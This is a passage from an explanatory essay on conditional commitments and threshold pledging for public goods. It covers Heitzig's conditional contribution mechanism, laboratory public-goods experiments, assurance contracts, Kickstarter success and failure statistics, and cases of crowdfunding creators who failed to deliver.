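The functions must not fall as others give more. This restriction guarantees that a largest feasible set exists, for the same reason as in the all-or-nothing game, and excludes contradictory promises such as "I will do the opposite of what you do". It would also exclude the hump-shaped schedules that some participants wrote in Zurich.

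Making ordinary schedules binding would achieve little alone. If everyone submitted the average schedule that Fischbacher and Gächter measured, the largest feasible contribution would be about 1.7 tokens out of 20, which is also where repeated play would settle. The mechanism helps only if people write stronger conditions once they know others are bound by theirs. The most useful schedule for this is a step function, in which a person gives a stated amount if each of the others gives at least a stated amount, and otherwise gives nothing extra.

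As in the simpler games, there are many Nash equilibria, and any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than without the mechanism can result from one. Heitzig narrows these down to strong equilibria, in which no group can make all its members better off by changing their functions together. Heitzig proves that the outcomes of strong equilibria are exactly those in the core. An outcome is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by acting on its own, with outsiders contributing only what they would give anyway.

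In the all-or-nothing game with five players, outcomes with three contributors are outside the core because all five players would rather contribute together. Outcomes with four contributors are in the core because the contributors can't get more than 24 points each without the free rider, who already has the highest payoff in the game and won't join any deviation. The core therefore contains the same outcomes that Reischmann's process leads to, including the unequal ones.

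The core can also exclude the outcome with the highest total welfare. Heitzig gives an example with three countries that face different climate damages and different costs of cutting emissions. Under the example's formulas, maximizing their total welfare would require the first country to cut 9 units and leave it with a welfare of 0, compared with 5.5 if each country acted alone. The first country would refuse. Heitzig writes that an ordinary Nash equilibrium could still sustain this outcome, but this claim conflicts with the theorem above, because the first country would be worse off than without the mechanism. To reach the joint optimum, the other two countries would have to compensate the first, and promises about emissions alone don't allow for that.

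Heitzig also describes how players could reach the core without negotiating. They start with functions that promise nothing extra, then take turns changing them. Each player finds the best outcome available under the others' current functions, and offers any contribution that would leave them as well off as that outcome. One round is enough to reach the core. But Heitzig acknowledges that this requires early movers to be generous, since they could often get more by offering less. In 100 simulations where countries made less generous offers over 30 years, nearly all runs came close to the core. The simulations don't show whether governments would behave this way.

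At the 1978 G7 summit in Bonn, governments agreed on a package of economic concessions after long preparation. Heitzig shows how eight commitments could have produced the same package. Six are conditional. The United States would reduce oil imports if France cut tariffs; France would cut tariffs if Germany stimulated growth; Germany would stimulate growth if Britain cut tariffs; Britain would cut tariffs if Japan stimulated growth and reduced its trade surplus; Japan would stimulate growth if Canada did; and Canada would stimulate growth if the United States reduced oil imports and inflation. The other two are unconditional promises by the United States to reduce inflation and by Japan to reduce its surplus. Because the conditional commitments form a circle, no country would have to act first. Choosing the largest feasible outcome carries out the whole package, but if one country in the circle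 withdrew, all six linked concessions would lapse.

### An agreement that needs everyone's consent

Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*, tested a stricter device that is closer to Tennenholtz's identical programs. Players can delegate their contribution to a mediator, who contributes for them only if everyone has delegated. The condition depends on the others' messages to the mediator, so contributing the same amount without delegating does not satisfy it.

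The participants were 96 students in Istanbul, who stayed in groups of four for ten rounds. Each had 20 points per round, and every point put in the pot paid 0.4 points to each of the four. They decided whether to consent to an agreement and, on the same screen, how much to give if it failed. The agreement committed everyone to giving all 20 points in half the sessions and 10 points in the other half.

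About 80% of participants consented at the start under both agreements. From the third round on, most groups with the full agreement formed it, and average contributions stayed at 75% or more of the maximum. Ten of these 12 groups reached agreement in more than half of the rounds. Only five of the 12 groups with the half agreement did, and their average contributions stayed below 50%.

The weaker agreement required less but did worse, apparently because of who refused it. Under the half agreement, people who refused consent chose higher contributions on average than people who consented, and some contributed more than the 10 points the agreement required. Gürdal and colleagues suggest that these participants were trying to signal that the group could do better. Others did not follow them, and these contributions faded. A compromise can thus lose the support of the people most willing to contribute,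 at least when it is the only agreement on offer.

Participants also learned to make the safest choice, which is to consent to the agreement and give nothing if it fails. The share who did this rose from about 15% under the half agreement and just over 20% under the full agreement to more than 50% under both. This is a clearer sign of learning than Reischmann found, perhaps because the choice was simpler. The experiment compared the two agreements only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either improved on the ordinary game.

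### Larger groups

In theory, a larger group need not weaken the mechanism. In the earlier ten-player game with a return of 20 cents on the dollar, a single conditional promise was far too weak to change anyone's behaviour. But if all ten players make their $10 conditional on the other nine contributing, a player who refuses saves $8 and loses the $18 they would have received from the other nine gifts, which are cancelled.

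Experiments with larger groups have had mixed results. Oechssler reports that Casari, Ordaz Cuevas and Tavoni, in *I will if you will in climate mitigation* (2025), showed that the mechanism works in groups as large as 15. But Detemple and Kosfeld, in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025), found that a different kind of voluntary commitment rarely succeeded in groups of 8 or 12.

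Detemple and Kosfeld had 308 students play for 20 rounds in fixed groups. At the start of each round, players said whether they were willing to commit their 10 points. Those who were willing learned how many others had joined them and then voted on the agreement, which a single vote against would stop. If it went ahead, each member contributed 10 points and paid a fee of 1 point, while the rest of the group could still choose whether to contribute.

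| | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to each player per point contributed | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Rounds in which an agreement formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Proposed agreements that included everyone | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Approval of agreements with at least 75% of the group, but not everyone | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Average contribution out of 10 points | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

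The unanimous vote is probably the main reason for the decline. About 20% of participants always voted against agreements that covered most of the group but not all of it, and this share did not vary significantly with group size. These participants nearly always voted in favour when everybody had joined. If one person in five votes this way, a random set of three people has a 51% chance of containing none of them, while a set of eleven has a 9% chance.

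Such people are conditional cooperators with a very strict condition. Suppose that in a group of 12, ten players are willing to contribute if at least nine others do, one insists on all 11 others, and one always refuses. Under Detemple and Kosfeld's rules, the strict player can join the ten willing players and then veto the agreement, which leaves everyone with 10 points if nobody contributes voluntarily. Under the conditional contribution mechanism, the strict player's message of 11 keeps only that player out. The ten willing players contribute and get 20 points each, before any fee, while the two outsiders get 30 each.

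The falling return may also have contributed. Detemple and Kosfeld lowered it so that an agreement covering the same share of the group would be equally profitable at every size, but this also made holding out more attractive. If the others go ahead anyway, a player who joins them loses 5 points in a group of four (10 points plus the fee, less a return of 6) and 9 points in a group of 12. In the larger groups, players who had stayed out were also less likely to change their minds after a failed vote. Earlier experiments found that cooperation falls with group size mainly when the individual return falls too, so a test with 15 players and a constant return would be considerably easier to pass. Oechssler's brief summary of the 15-player result doesn't include the return.

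The 1-point fee makes agreements a little less profitable, but it was the same at every size, so it can't explain the decline by itself. A lack of practice can't explain it either, since Reischmann's groups also had 20 rounds.

Gürdal and colleagues' experiment suggests that requiring unanimity does less damage when nobody can free ride on an agreement. Their groups of four reached the full agreement most of the time, with a return of only 0.4. Detemple and Kosfeld's groups of four formed agreements in 39% of rounds, despite a higher return of 0.6. In Gürdal and colleagues' game, a player who stayed out stopped the agreement for everyone. In Detemple and Kosfeld's, a player had a reason to wait because the others might go ahead anyway. The conditional contribution mechanism lets each contributor decide how much free riding to tolerate. In a group of five, a player who sends 3 accepts one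 free rider, while a player who sends 4 accepts none.

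## Threshold pledging: from provision-point experiments to Kickstarter

The conditional contribution mechanism needs a computer to reconcile everybody's separate conditions. Most fundraisers use a cruder device, the assurance contract, in which everybody has the same condition. The organizer keeps the money only if total pledges reach a threshold, and otherwise refunds the contributors or never charges them.

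### Two neighbours and a streetlight

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, worked out the theory using the example of a streetlight. People pledge as much as they like towards it. If the pledges cover the cost, the organizer builds the light; otherwise, everyone gets their money back.

Suppose the light costs $100 and is worth $60 to each of two neighbours. As with the earlier threshold pot, pledges in the efficient equilibria add up to exactly the cost. Each neighbour might pledge $50 and end up $10 better off, or one might pledge $60 and the other $40. Any split of the $100 works if neither neighbour pledges more than $60.

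Both neighbours pledging nothing is also an equilibrium, since either one alone would have to pay $100 for something worth $60. So is a pledge of $30 each, because either would have to go up to $70 to get the light built. Refunds add bad equilibria like this second one, because without them both neighbours would rather keep their $30.

But refunds also make the bad equilibria fragile. Neither neighbour gains by pledging more than $60, because the pledge is either refunded or spent on a light that is worth less to them. If each assumes that the other won't pledge that much, a pledge of less than $40 can never get the light built, while a pledge of $45 might, and is refunded if it doesn't. So both pledge more than $40, and either can then profitably cover any remaining shortfall. Bagnoli and Lipman prove a similar result for any number of people, allowing for a small chance that others make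 mistakes. The outcomes that survive are exactly those in the core, so the light gets built whenever it is worth more to the group than it costs.

The proof assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. People who don't know this have a reason to pledge less and accept some risk of failure. Bagnoli and Lipman show that their good equilibria still exist when this uncertainty is small, but it is large among strangers on the internet.

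The good also has to be all-or-nothing, because free riding returns when a smaller total buys a smaller version of it. Suppose the two neighbours could have one light for $100 or two for $230, and each values the first at $100 and the second at $70. Two lights are best for them jointly, but to fund both, one neighbour must pay at least $115. By pledging $100 less, that neighbour would lose only the second light, worth $70. Bagnoli and Lipman avoid this by raising money for one light at a time, though their proof then needs stronger assumptions about how people reason.

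### Refunds in the laboratory

People might refuse to contribute to a threshold good because they fear losing their money or because they hope others will pay. Refunds address only the fear of loss. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues tested the two motives separately in a 1986 experiment. Each member of a seven-person group had $5 to give or keep, and all seven received $10 if enough people gave. When the group needed three contributors, 51% of people gave without refunds and 61% with them. When it needed five, 64% gave without refunds and 65% with them. In another version, the experimenters reduced the payout to people who kept their $5 so that they ended up no better off than contributors. The share who gave then rose to 86% when three contributors were needed and 93% when five were.

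Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) got a more favourable result for refunds when they let people give any amount. *Voluntary revelation of the demand for public goods* (Rondeau, Schulze and Poe, 1999) reports that refunds significantly increased contributions in that experiment. Isaac and colleagues also tried three thresholds. As in Suleiman and Rapoport's experiment, higher thresholds brought in more money but groups missed them more often, and here the extra money disappeared as the groups kept playing. Their game was not strictly all-or-nothing, because contributions above the threshold increased the payout.

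Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, removed that complication. Their groups of ten mostly played 25 rounds, and each player started every round with 10 tokens. If the group reached the threshold, everyone received the same reward, however much they had given. These are the results for the highest threshold, 75 tokens:

| Reward to each player | Average total in last five rounds, no refund | Rounds that reached 75, no refund | Average total in last five rounds, with refund | Rounds that reached 75, with refund |
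|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 2 | 73.8 and 65.9 (two groups) | 2 and 3 |
| 22.5 | 31.1 | 0 | 72.2 | 10 |
| 32.5 | 3.6 | 4 | 75.7 | 9 |

Refunds stopped contributions from collapsing, but they did not reliably get groups to the threshold. With a reward of 10, one of the groups with refunds averaged 72 tokens over the session but missed the threshold in 23 of its 25 rounds. Experimenters call this cheap riding, where people contribute but try to give slightly less than their share. When the threshold was only 25 tokens, refunds mattered much less. With a reward of 20, a group without refunds reached that threshold in 16 rounds and a group with them in 12. Most of these comparisons involved only one or two groups, so the broad contrast at the high threshold is more reliable than any single figure.

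Rondeau and colleagues tested larger groups, first comparing three groups of six students with a class of 50. The students knew what the good was worth to them, but not the threshold or the other students' values. If pledges exceeded the threshold, contributors got the excess back in proportion to what they pledged. The groups of six pledged 67% of what the good was worth to them, and the class of 50 pledged 107%. Three further groups of 45 pledged 96%, 95% and 113%.

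The small and large groups differed in more than size, which confounds the comparison. The small groups were volunteers at the start of a repeated game, while the class played once, for four times as much money. The large groups also did not behave as Bagnoli and Lipman predict. In one, the students knew the group had 45 people and the threshold was $45, so the obvious equilibrium was for each to pledge $1. Only seven did, and the average pledge was $2.89. The group pledged about $130 in total, nearly three times the threshold.

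The rebate probably explains much of this generosity, since the average student in that group paid only $1 after it. Some students even pledged more than the good was worth to them. Rondeau and colleagues suggest that altruism was one reason, and that some students may have thought the refund and rebate protected them from any loss. Others pledged too little, and the over- and underpledging roughly cancelled out. A fundraiser who keeps the excess can't count on the same result.

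Thresholds also have a drawback, because a group that just misses one gets nothing. In later experiments by Rondeau et al. (2005), the threshold mechanism was generally more efficient than ordinary voluntary giving, but ordinary giving captured more of the available benefit when the good was worth less than 1.4 times its cost.

### Green electricity by telephone

In the 1990s, Niagara Mohawk, an electricity company in New York State, planned a programme called GreenChoice that worked much like these experiments. Customers would pay an extra $6 a month. If the company raised $864,000, it would fund a renewable energy plant to serve 1,200 homes and plant 50,000 trees. If too few customers had joined after a year, it would cancel the programme and refund everyone. *The Private Provision of Public Goods* (Rose, Clark and colleagues, 1999) tested the scheme first in a classroom and then on real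 customers.

In the classroom, 100 students received $5 each and could pay $3 to join a group investment. If at least 40 joined, all 100 students received a payout, including those who hadn't joined. If fewer joined, the joiners got their $3 back. The payouts were $0.50, $1.75, $3, $4.25 or $5.50, with 20 students assigned to each. Each joiner beyond the fortieth also earned everyone a bonus of 3 cents. If students had joined whenever their payout exceeded the fee, 40 would have joined, plus some of the 20 whose payout equalled it. In fact 47 joined, so the investment went ahead.

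As in Rondeau and colleagues' experiment, students erred in both directions, which that total doesn't show. Students with higher payouts were more likely to join, but some joined for a payout of 50 cents and many with high payouts stayed out. When Rose and colleagues asked how many others had joined, no student answered 39, the only number that would have made their own decision decisive. The streetlight equilibrium depends on each neighbour knowing that the light won't get built without their pledge. In this group of 100, apparently nobody thought the outcome depended on their own decision, but the group still reached the threshold.

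For the field trial, Rose and colleagues randomly sampled 206 households in the Buffalo area and completed telephone interviews with 142. They described the programme, including the threshold and the refund, and offered to sign people up on the spot. Twenty-nine households agreed, or 20% of those who completed the interview and 16% of everyone the interviewers reached. The programme needed only about 1% of the company's 1.2 million customers to join.

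These are high rates for a green electricity scheme. In another trial, which also told every customer about the offer but asked for ordinary voluntary contributions, 5.6% to 10% signed up. But that trial involved different customers, and Rose and colleagues had no comparison group that heard the same offer without a threshold. Nobody in Buffalo ever paid, because Niagara Mohawk ran into financial trouble and suspended the programme. In Traverse City, Michigan, where 200 customers funded a windmill through a similar scheme, about 5% of those who first signed up backed out.

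The respondents liked the refund much more than the threshold. The refund made 46% of them more interested in the programme and 9% less interested, while the threshold made 16% more interested and 27% less. Yet other things equal, people who liked the threshold were more likely to sign up, while people who liked the refund were not. This fits the experiment by Dawes and colleagues, in which refunds had little effect on what people did.

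None of the 142 respondents remembered hearing of GreenChoice before the call. Niagara Mohawk had cancelled most of its advertising, and fewer than 3.3% of customers signed up through its brochures and bill inserts. An assurance contract can't help people who don't know it exists, and some crowdfunding campaigns may fail for the same reason.

### From pledge to payment on Kickstarter

Kickstarter, which started in 2009, is the best-known crowdfunding site that uses a threshold. A creator describes a project, such as a board game or a film, and sets a goal and a deadline up to 60 days away. Backers choose an amount, usually in return for a reward such as a copy of the game, and enter their card details. The site may reserve the amount on the card in advance, but it charges the card only if pledges have reached the goal by the deadline, so a failed campaign requires no refunds.

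A Kickstarter pledge is only partly binding. Backers can reduce or cancel it while the campaign is running, except in the last 24 hours if this would drop the total below the goal. Cards can also fail when Kickstarter charges them, and backers then have a week to fix the problem. Since pledges at the deadline decide whether a campaign succeeds, a creator who only just reaches the goal may collect less than that amount. Kickstarter also takes 5% of what successful campaigns raise, and card processing costs roughly another 3%.

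Kickstarter's *The Creative Download* (2025) counts more than 654,000 campaigns and $8.5 billion in pledges since 2009. The reference publisher EBSCO, citing the company's website, reports that 25 million backers had funded 292,730 projects by January 2026. Kickstarter's *Stats* page, which has the most detailed breakdown, put the success rate at 41.39% of finished campaigns in April 2024.

Recent campaigns have probably done better than that. About 35,400 more succeeded between April 2024 and January 2026. If creators kept launching projects at the 2024 rate of about 35,500 a year, around 57% succeeded.

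### Where failed campaigns stop

Most failed campaigns come nowhere near their goal. The April 2024 figures break down as follows:

| Share of goal raised | Failed campaigns | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56,362 | 15% |
| 1% to 20% | 238,871 | 66% |
| 21% to 40% | 37,997 | 10% |
| 41% to 60% | 17,096 | 5% |
| 61% to 80% | 7,498 | 2% |
| 81% to 99% | 6,622 | 2% |

Campaigns that raised more than 20% of their goal succeeded 79% of the time, and those that raised more than 60% succeeded about 95% of the time. Failed campaigns attracted about $610 million in pledges, compared with $7.3 billion for successful ones.

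This is almost the reverse of what Cadsby and Maynes saw in their groups with refunds, which repeatedly fell just short of the threshold. One likely reason is that their players chose simultaneously, while Kickstarter backers can see the running total and the time left. If a campaign is $300 short with two days to go, the people who want it to succeed know exactly how much more it needs. Cheap riding over the last few dollars, at least, causes few Kickstarter campaigns to fail.

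The other kind of coordination failure is harder to rule out. In the bad streetlight equilibrium, the neighbours want the light and would jointly pay for it, but each holds back because the other hasn't pledged. A campaign stuck there would look just like one that nobody wanted or had heard of. All three end up at or near zero, and Kickstarter's totals don't include people who would have pledged if they had expected the campaign to succeed.

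In theory, refunds should make this sort of pessimism rare, because pledging to a doomed campaign wastes only a few minutes. But even that may put people off if they are sure the campaign will fail. The 79% figure may mean that early pledges encourage later ones, or simply that campaigns with many interested people pass 20% on the way to their goal. To find out, researchers would have to give early money to campaigns chosen at random. From the shape of the table, I'd guess that most failed campaigns lacked demand or publicity, but the table alone can't establish this.

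### Private rewards and chosen thresholds

Even the successful campaigns are weaker evidence about funding public goods than the totals suggest, because most backers are buying something. Someone who wants a board game has to pledge to receive a copy, so there is little room to free ride. Games, design and technology account for about 71% of the money pledged on Kickstarter. Journalism, which is a public good when anyone can read it for free, accounts for less than 0.3%, and only 23.5% of journalism campaigns succeed. That low rate is only weak evidence that pledging works badly for public goods, since technology campaigns succeed no more often and some of the journalism is not free to read.

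For a private good, the threshold instead protects buyers from paying for a product that attracts too few orders to be made. Printing a game, for example, may only make sense for 1,000 copies or more. *Gaining Assurances* (Lee 2012) places daily-deal sites such as Groupon in the same family of conditional money-back guarantees, although a discounted restaurant meal is a private good. Kickstarter still has a public element, because people who don't back the game may be able to buy it later, and some backers pay more than their reward is worth to them. The site doesn't report how much of the money pledged is this extra amount.

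In Bagnoli and Lipman's model, the threshold is the cost of the streetlight, but on Kickstarter the creator chooses it and may set it well below the real cost to improve the odds of getting any money. The campaign then counts as a success even though the money can't pay for the project, which is one way backers end up with nothing.

Creators can also help to meet their own thresholds. If a campaign with a $10,000 goal has $9,500 in pledges, the creator can pledge the missing $500, through a friend's account if necessary. Kickstarter then pays that $500 back along with everyone else's money, less fees, so the creator secures the $9,500 for about $40. Backers who relied on the threshold as a sign that enough other people wanted the project can't easily tell when this has happened. Not every creator does this, or can afford to. Among technology campaigns, 985 failed after raising 81% to 99%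 of their goal, more than the 601 that stopped between 61% and 80%.

### Keeping whatever comes in

Some platforms let creators keep the money even if they miss the goal. Cumming, Leboeuf and Schwienbacher compared this rule with all-or-nothing funding in *Crowdfunding models* (2020), using campaigns on Indiegogo, where creators could choose between the two. All-or-nothing campaigns reached their goals more often.

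Cumming and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A creator who chooses all-or-nothing risks getting no money, but assures backers that the project won't go ahead without enough funding. That assurance matters most for projects that can't be scaled down. In their data, large projects of this kind tended to use all-or-nothing, while small projects that could run on a smaller budget tended to keep what they raised.

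This self-selection makes it hard to say how much the rule itself matters. Creators confident of reaching their goal risk less under an all-or-nothing rule, so their campaigns might have done better under either rule. Measuring success by whether a campaign reaches its goal also favors all-or-nothing campaigns. A creator who keeps the money either way has little reason to set a modest goal or raise the last $500, and a campaign that stops at 70% may still pay for most of what its backers wanted.

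The two-streetlight example suggests when the choice should matter most. If half the money buys half the good, a backer who gives less only makes the project slightly smaller, and a threshold would prevent a partial result that people value. But if half the money buys nothing useful, as with a bridge, backers get nothing for their contributions unless they are refunded.

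## Creators who do not deliver after the threshold is met

Backers can end up with nothing even when a campaign succeeds. The threshold determines only whether they pay, and Kickstarter gives the creator the money soon after the campaign ends, before the creator has delivered anything. In 2015, the Washington State Attorney General's Office read Kickstarter's terms as requiring creators to deliver every promised reward or refund the backers. But a backer who has lost $50 has little reason to sue.

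### Mollick's survey

The best estimate of how often creators default comes from *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter* (Mollick, 2015), a survey of backers. Kickstarter invited Mollick, a business professor, to do the study and helped gather the data. He did the analysis independently and without pay, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *9% of Kickstarter projects fail*.

Mollick concluded that about 9% of funded projects failed to deliver their rewards, with a possible range of 5% to 14%. He based this on a survey sent to 456,751 backers of 65,326 projects funded between 2009 and May 2015, usually seven backers per project. The sample included every project that had raised more than $1,000 and a portion of the smaller ones. He received replies from 47,188 people, who had backed 30,323 of the projects.

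He counted a reward as a failure if the backer never expected to get it (5.2% of replies) or had received something other than what the creator promised (2%). Backers of the same project sometimes disagreed, so he needed a further rule to classify projects. The share of projects that failed is 9.95% if one complaint is enough, 8.6% if at least half of the respondents have to complain, and 5.6% if all of them do. The three rules often give the same result, because the average project had only 1.56 respondents. At least 44% of the projects must have had just one, whose answer alone decided the classification under all three rules.

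Nearly nine in ten of the people Mollick wrote to did not reply. Angry backers may have been keener to answer, which would make the estimated failure rate too high, or they may have stopped opening Kickstarter's emails, which would make it too low. Mollick considered bias unlikely because response rates were acceptable in every category, though the share of projects with at least one reply was 83% for games and only 31% for dance. Even good coverage of projects doesn't show that the backers who answered had the same experiences as those who didn't.

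Respondents who were still waiting are a bigger problem for the estimate. Another 18.8% had not received their reward but still expected it, and Mollick did not count them as failures. If a quarter of them never got anything, the share of respondents with a failed reward would rise from 7.2% to about 12%. Older projects failed more often. According to Canada Media Fund's *Failing After a Crowdfunding Campaign*, between 8.6% and 13.9% of projects from before 2012 failed, depending on the rule for counting failures. Mollick attributes the higher failure rate to less experienced creators and backers, but older projects also had more time to fail. Both explanations are plausible, and a single survey can't separate them.

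The survey also measured whether backers received their rewards, not whether creators finished their projects. A finished film counts as a failure if the creator never sent backers the DVD. For a public good, an unfinished project could count as a success, since someone raising money for a mural could send out all the T-shirts and never paint it.

Only about 13% of backers of failed projects received a refund or other compensation, according to mxdwn Games, and 17% said they understood why the project had failed. Combining these figures, roughly 6% of all respondents received neither the promised reward nor any compensation.

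### Evidence since 2015

No later survey has matched Mollick's in scale, so the best figure is now about eleven years old. About two thirds of all projects funded on Kickstarter were funded after his paper appeared. Oo, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Still Waiting for Rewards?*, note that research on crowdfunding has mostly overlooked what happens after the money comes in. They studied how creators' motivation affects delivery, not how often creators default. An employee of a company that ships rewards for creators still relies on Mollick's range in an undated guest post on Kickstarter's blog.

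Kleefeld on Comics' *Personal Kickstarter Stats v2* (2025) counts 295 successful projects that one backer supported and whose rewards were due by August 2025. Creators had delivered rewards for 270, refunded two and still owed rewards for 23. These results are close to Mollick's estimate, but they are only a rough check because they reflect one person's taste and judgement.

News reports from autumn 2026 show that the problem persists, but they can't show how common it is, because successful deliveries rarely make the news. The largest case involves Steamforged, a British board game publisher that cut about a third of its staff earlier in the year. Didymus-True (2026), in *Steamforged crowdfunding concerns grow as updates dry up, refund requests go unresolved*, counts nine campaigns with outstanding obligations, which together raised almost £19 million. The biggest raised almost £6.3 million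 from nearly 15,000 people, who were expecting a game in November 2024. Some of the other rewards were not yet due or were only partly outstanding, so the £19 million total overstates the amount in default. Plunkett (2026), in *EGM 'Compendium' Kickstarter Raises $1.8 Million*, reports that backers of a book about a video game magazine were still waiting for it in September.

Long delays make it hard to tell when a creator has defaulted. For *Characteristics of On-time and Late Reward Delivery Projects* (2017), three people read the updates and comments on a sample of 2,949 funded projects and classed 1,003 as on time and 1,195 as late, counting a project as late if any of its rewards was late. If half of all creators who eventually deliver are late, backers can't tell much from a missed date, and a creator who has given up can keep promising delivery for years.

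### A cooler that cost more than its price

The Coolest Cooler was a picnic cooler with a built-in blender and Bluetooth speaker. In 2014 it raised more than $13 million from 62,642 backers, a Kickstarter record at the time. Most of the backers who complained in the press had paid $185 plus $15 for shipping and expected their coolers in early 2015.

The price was too low to cover the cost of each cooler. In a 2017 message to backers, which GeekWire published in full, the founder, Ryan Grepper, said that each cooler cost about $235 to make and ship, even with development and tooling already paid for. At that rate, supplying one cooler to each backer would have cost about $14.7 million, more than the campaign had raised. A high threshold would not have helped, because extra backers help to cover fixed costs but add to the loss when the price is below the cost of each unit.

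The Next Web's *Coolest Cooler tells backers it needs another $15 million to complete orders* (2016) reported that about 36,000 backers were still waiting by March 2016 and that the company was seeking another $15 million. Meanwhile, the company was selling coolers on Amazon. Grepper argued that only the profit from retail sales could pay for the remaining rewards, and that giving the whole stock to backers would satisfy fewer than 2% of them and bankrupt the company. He may well have been right by then, but the retail sales meant that new customers got their coolers before the people who had paid to develop the product.

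Oregon's justice department investigated Coolest after receiving 315 complaints in a year, according to Engadget's *Oregon authorities are investigating Kickstarter darling Coolest* (2016). Kicktraq's *Coolest Cooler settles with Oregon Department of Justice* explains that the 2017 settlement gave priority to 873 customers, who were either backers in Oregon or people elsewhere who had already complained to the department. For the other 19,000 or so, the company had to set aside 10% of its profits from future sales, so they would receive nothing from this arrangement if it made no profit. The company closed in December 2019, and Grepper blamed American tariffs on Chinese imports. About 40,000 backers had received coolers, but more than 20,000 had not and could claim at most $20 each, a tenth of what many had paid. GeekWire could not establish whether the company had enough cash to pay those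 claims.

Grepper said the investigation had vindicated him, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he pocketed the money. At $235 each, the 40,000 coolers alone would have cost about $9.4 million.

### Two cases in court

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought its first crowdfunding case in 2015, against Erik Chevalier. He had set a goal of $35,000 for a board game called The Doom That Came to Atlantic City and raised over $122,000. Most of the 1,246 backers gave at least $75 and were promised pewter figurines in return. Chevalier reported progress for 14 months, then cancelled the project and promised refunds, but backers received neither the rewards nor the refunds. According to the FTC's complaint, he had spent most of the money on himself, including on rent, a move to Oregon and licences for another project.

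Chevalier agreed to a settlement that barred him from deceiving backers again and imposed a judgment of $111,793.71. The FTC suspended the judgment because he couldn't pay, and he would owe the money only if he had lied about his finances.

Washington State had sued a smaller creator in 2014. Altius Management, run by Edward Polchlopek, had raised $25,146 from 810 backers for a deck called Asylum Playing Cards, due in December 2012. When a court ruled in July 2015, the company had not communicated with its backers for two years. The court ordered Polchlopek and Altius to pay $54,851, more than twice what the campaign had raised. This included $31,000 in civil penalties, $23,183 for the cost of bringing the case, and $668 in restitution, about $22 for each of the 31 backers who lived in Washington. The order gave the other 779 nothing, though the state encouraged them to complain to their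 own attorneys general.

Jenkins (2015) reports in *Strange Twist In 'Asylum Playing Cards' Crowdfunding Case* that backers began receiving their cards the same week. The lawsuit may have prompted this, and the penalties may have deterred other creators. But the state spent almost as much on the case as the campaign had raised, so lawsuits are not a practical way to recover money from most small defaults.

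### Paying creators in stages

In *A Theory of Crowdfunding*, Strausz (2017) analyses a simpler remedy, paying creators part of the money only when they deliver. In his model, a creator with no money of their own can either finish the project or "run" with a share α of whatever they have received. Running can mean fleeing, delivering something worthless that fits the description, or convincingly claiming that the project failed. The remaining share, 1 − α, is the cost of running, including any expected fines.

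Suppose a board game costs $10,000 to develop and $10 per copy to make, and each interested person would pay $50 for it. The game is worth making if at least 250 people want it, since each pays $40 more than their copy costs to make, which goes towards development. Now suppose the creator could take the money without making the game, and would get to keep half of it.

| Backers | Profit from finishing | Gain from running if paid everything at once | Gain from running if paid only $10,000 at first |
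|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | $0 | $6,250 | $5,000 |
| 300 | $2,000 | $7,500 | $5,000 |
| 375 | $5,000 | $9,375 | $5,000 |
| 500 | $10,000 | $12,500 | $5,000 |
| 700 | $18,000 | $17,500 | $5,000 |

If the full payment comes at once, a creator who cares only about money runs off with it unless there are at least 667 backers. If a creator who ran could keep 80% or more of the money, no number of backers would be enough to make them finish. With staged payment, the creator receives the $10,000 needed for development first and the rest on delivery. With 375 or more backers, finishing is then at least as profitable as running.

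In general, if *n*\* is the number of backers that makes a project worthwhile, staged payment requires a threshold of

(1 + α) × *n*\*

This protection prevents some good projects. A game that 300 people want would be worth $2,000 more than it costs, but a threshold of 375 rules it out. Strausz shows that the threshold can be lower if the creator learns only that pledges have reached it, not by how much they exceed it. If 300 and 450 backers are equally likely, the creator expects 375 on average and has no reason to take the money without delivering, even if the true number is 300.

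In this model, the creator can pay for manufacturing out of the final payment, but real creators often have to pay the printer before they can deliver. If the creator in the example also needs the $10 per copy in advance, running off with the money becomes more tempting, and the threshold rises from 375 to 429.

Strausz argues that Kickstarter already defers payment indirectly. People who want the product can stop pledging once the campaign reaches its goal and buy a copy later, so a creator who takes the money and does not deliver loses those later sales. He cites Mollick's earlier finding that successful campaigns tend to beat their goals by small margins. But Chevalier raised about three and a half times his goal, and the prospect of later sales did not lead him to deliver the game. Most public goods also lack this protection, because nobody needs to buy access to a streetlight after it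 is installed.

Hurkens and Ellman (2018), in a comment also titled *A Theory of Crowdfunding*, reject the further claim that this arrangement is optimal. They object that Strausz's proof in effect lets consumers opt out after learning the creator's true costs, which makes little sense when the worry is that creators lie. In their example, tolerating some risk of fraud raises both profit and welfare. Eliminating default might block too many good projects, so a 9% default rate does not prove that a platform is badly designed.

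### Other partial remedies

Strausz also assumes that development always succeeds if the creator tries, so his model doesn't cover honest miscalculation. Staged payment could not have made a $235 cooler profitable at $200, but it might have limited backers' losses, because a platform that released money batch by batch would have had some left to refund when the overrun became clear. Someone would then have had to decide whether to stop. Milestone payments generally have this difficulty, because a neutral party has to hold the money and judge whether the creator has met each milestone, and backers depend on that party's honesty and competence.

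Backers with a right to a refund can recover only what the creator still has, and Chevalier promised refunds after he had spent the money. Refunds work better when a solvent creator has plainly broken the agreement. *Years-late RPG adventure project embraces AI, is forced to refund angry backers* (Carter, 2026) reports that the publisher of a role-playing adventure collection announced in September 2026 that it was dropping the promised game system and art style and embracing AI, and that backers' anger forced it to offer refunds. A refund bonus might signal a creator's confidence, but backers receive it only if the campaign fails to reach its threshold, so it doesn't compensate them when a funded project isn't delivered.

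Platform rules mostly apply before the creator receives the money. Kickstarter requires creators of gadgets to show a prototype, and after the Coolest campaign it added a budgeting tool and a notice to new backers that backing a project is not the same as buying a product. These measures may prevent some mistakes and correct some expectations, but none of them withholds money from the creator.

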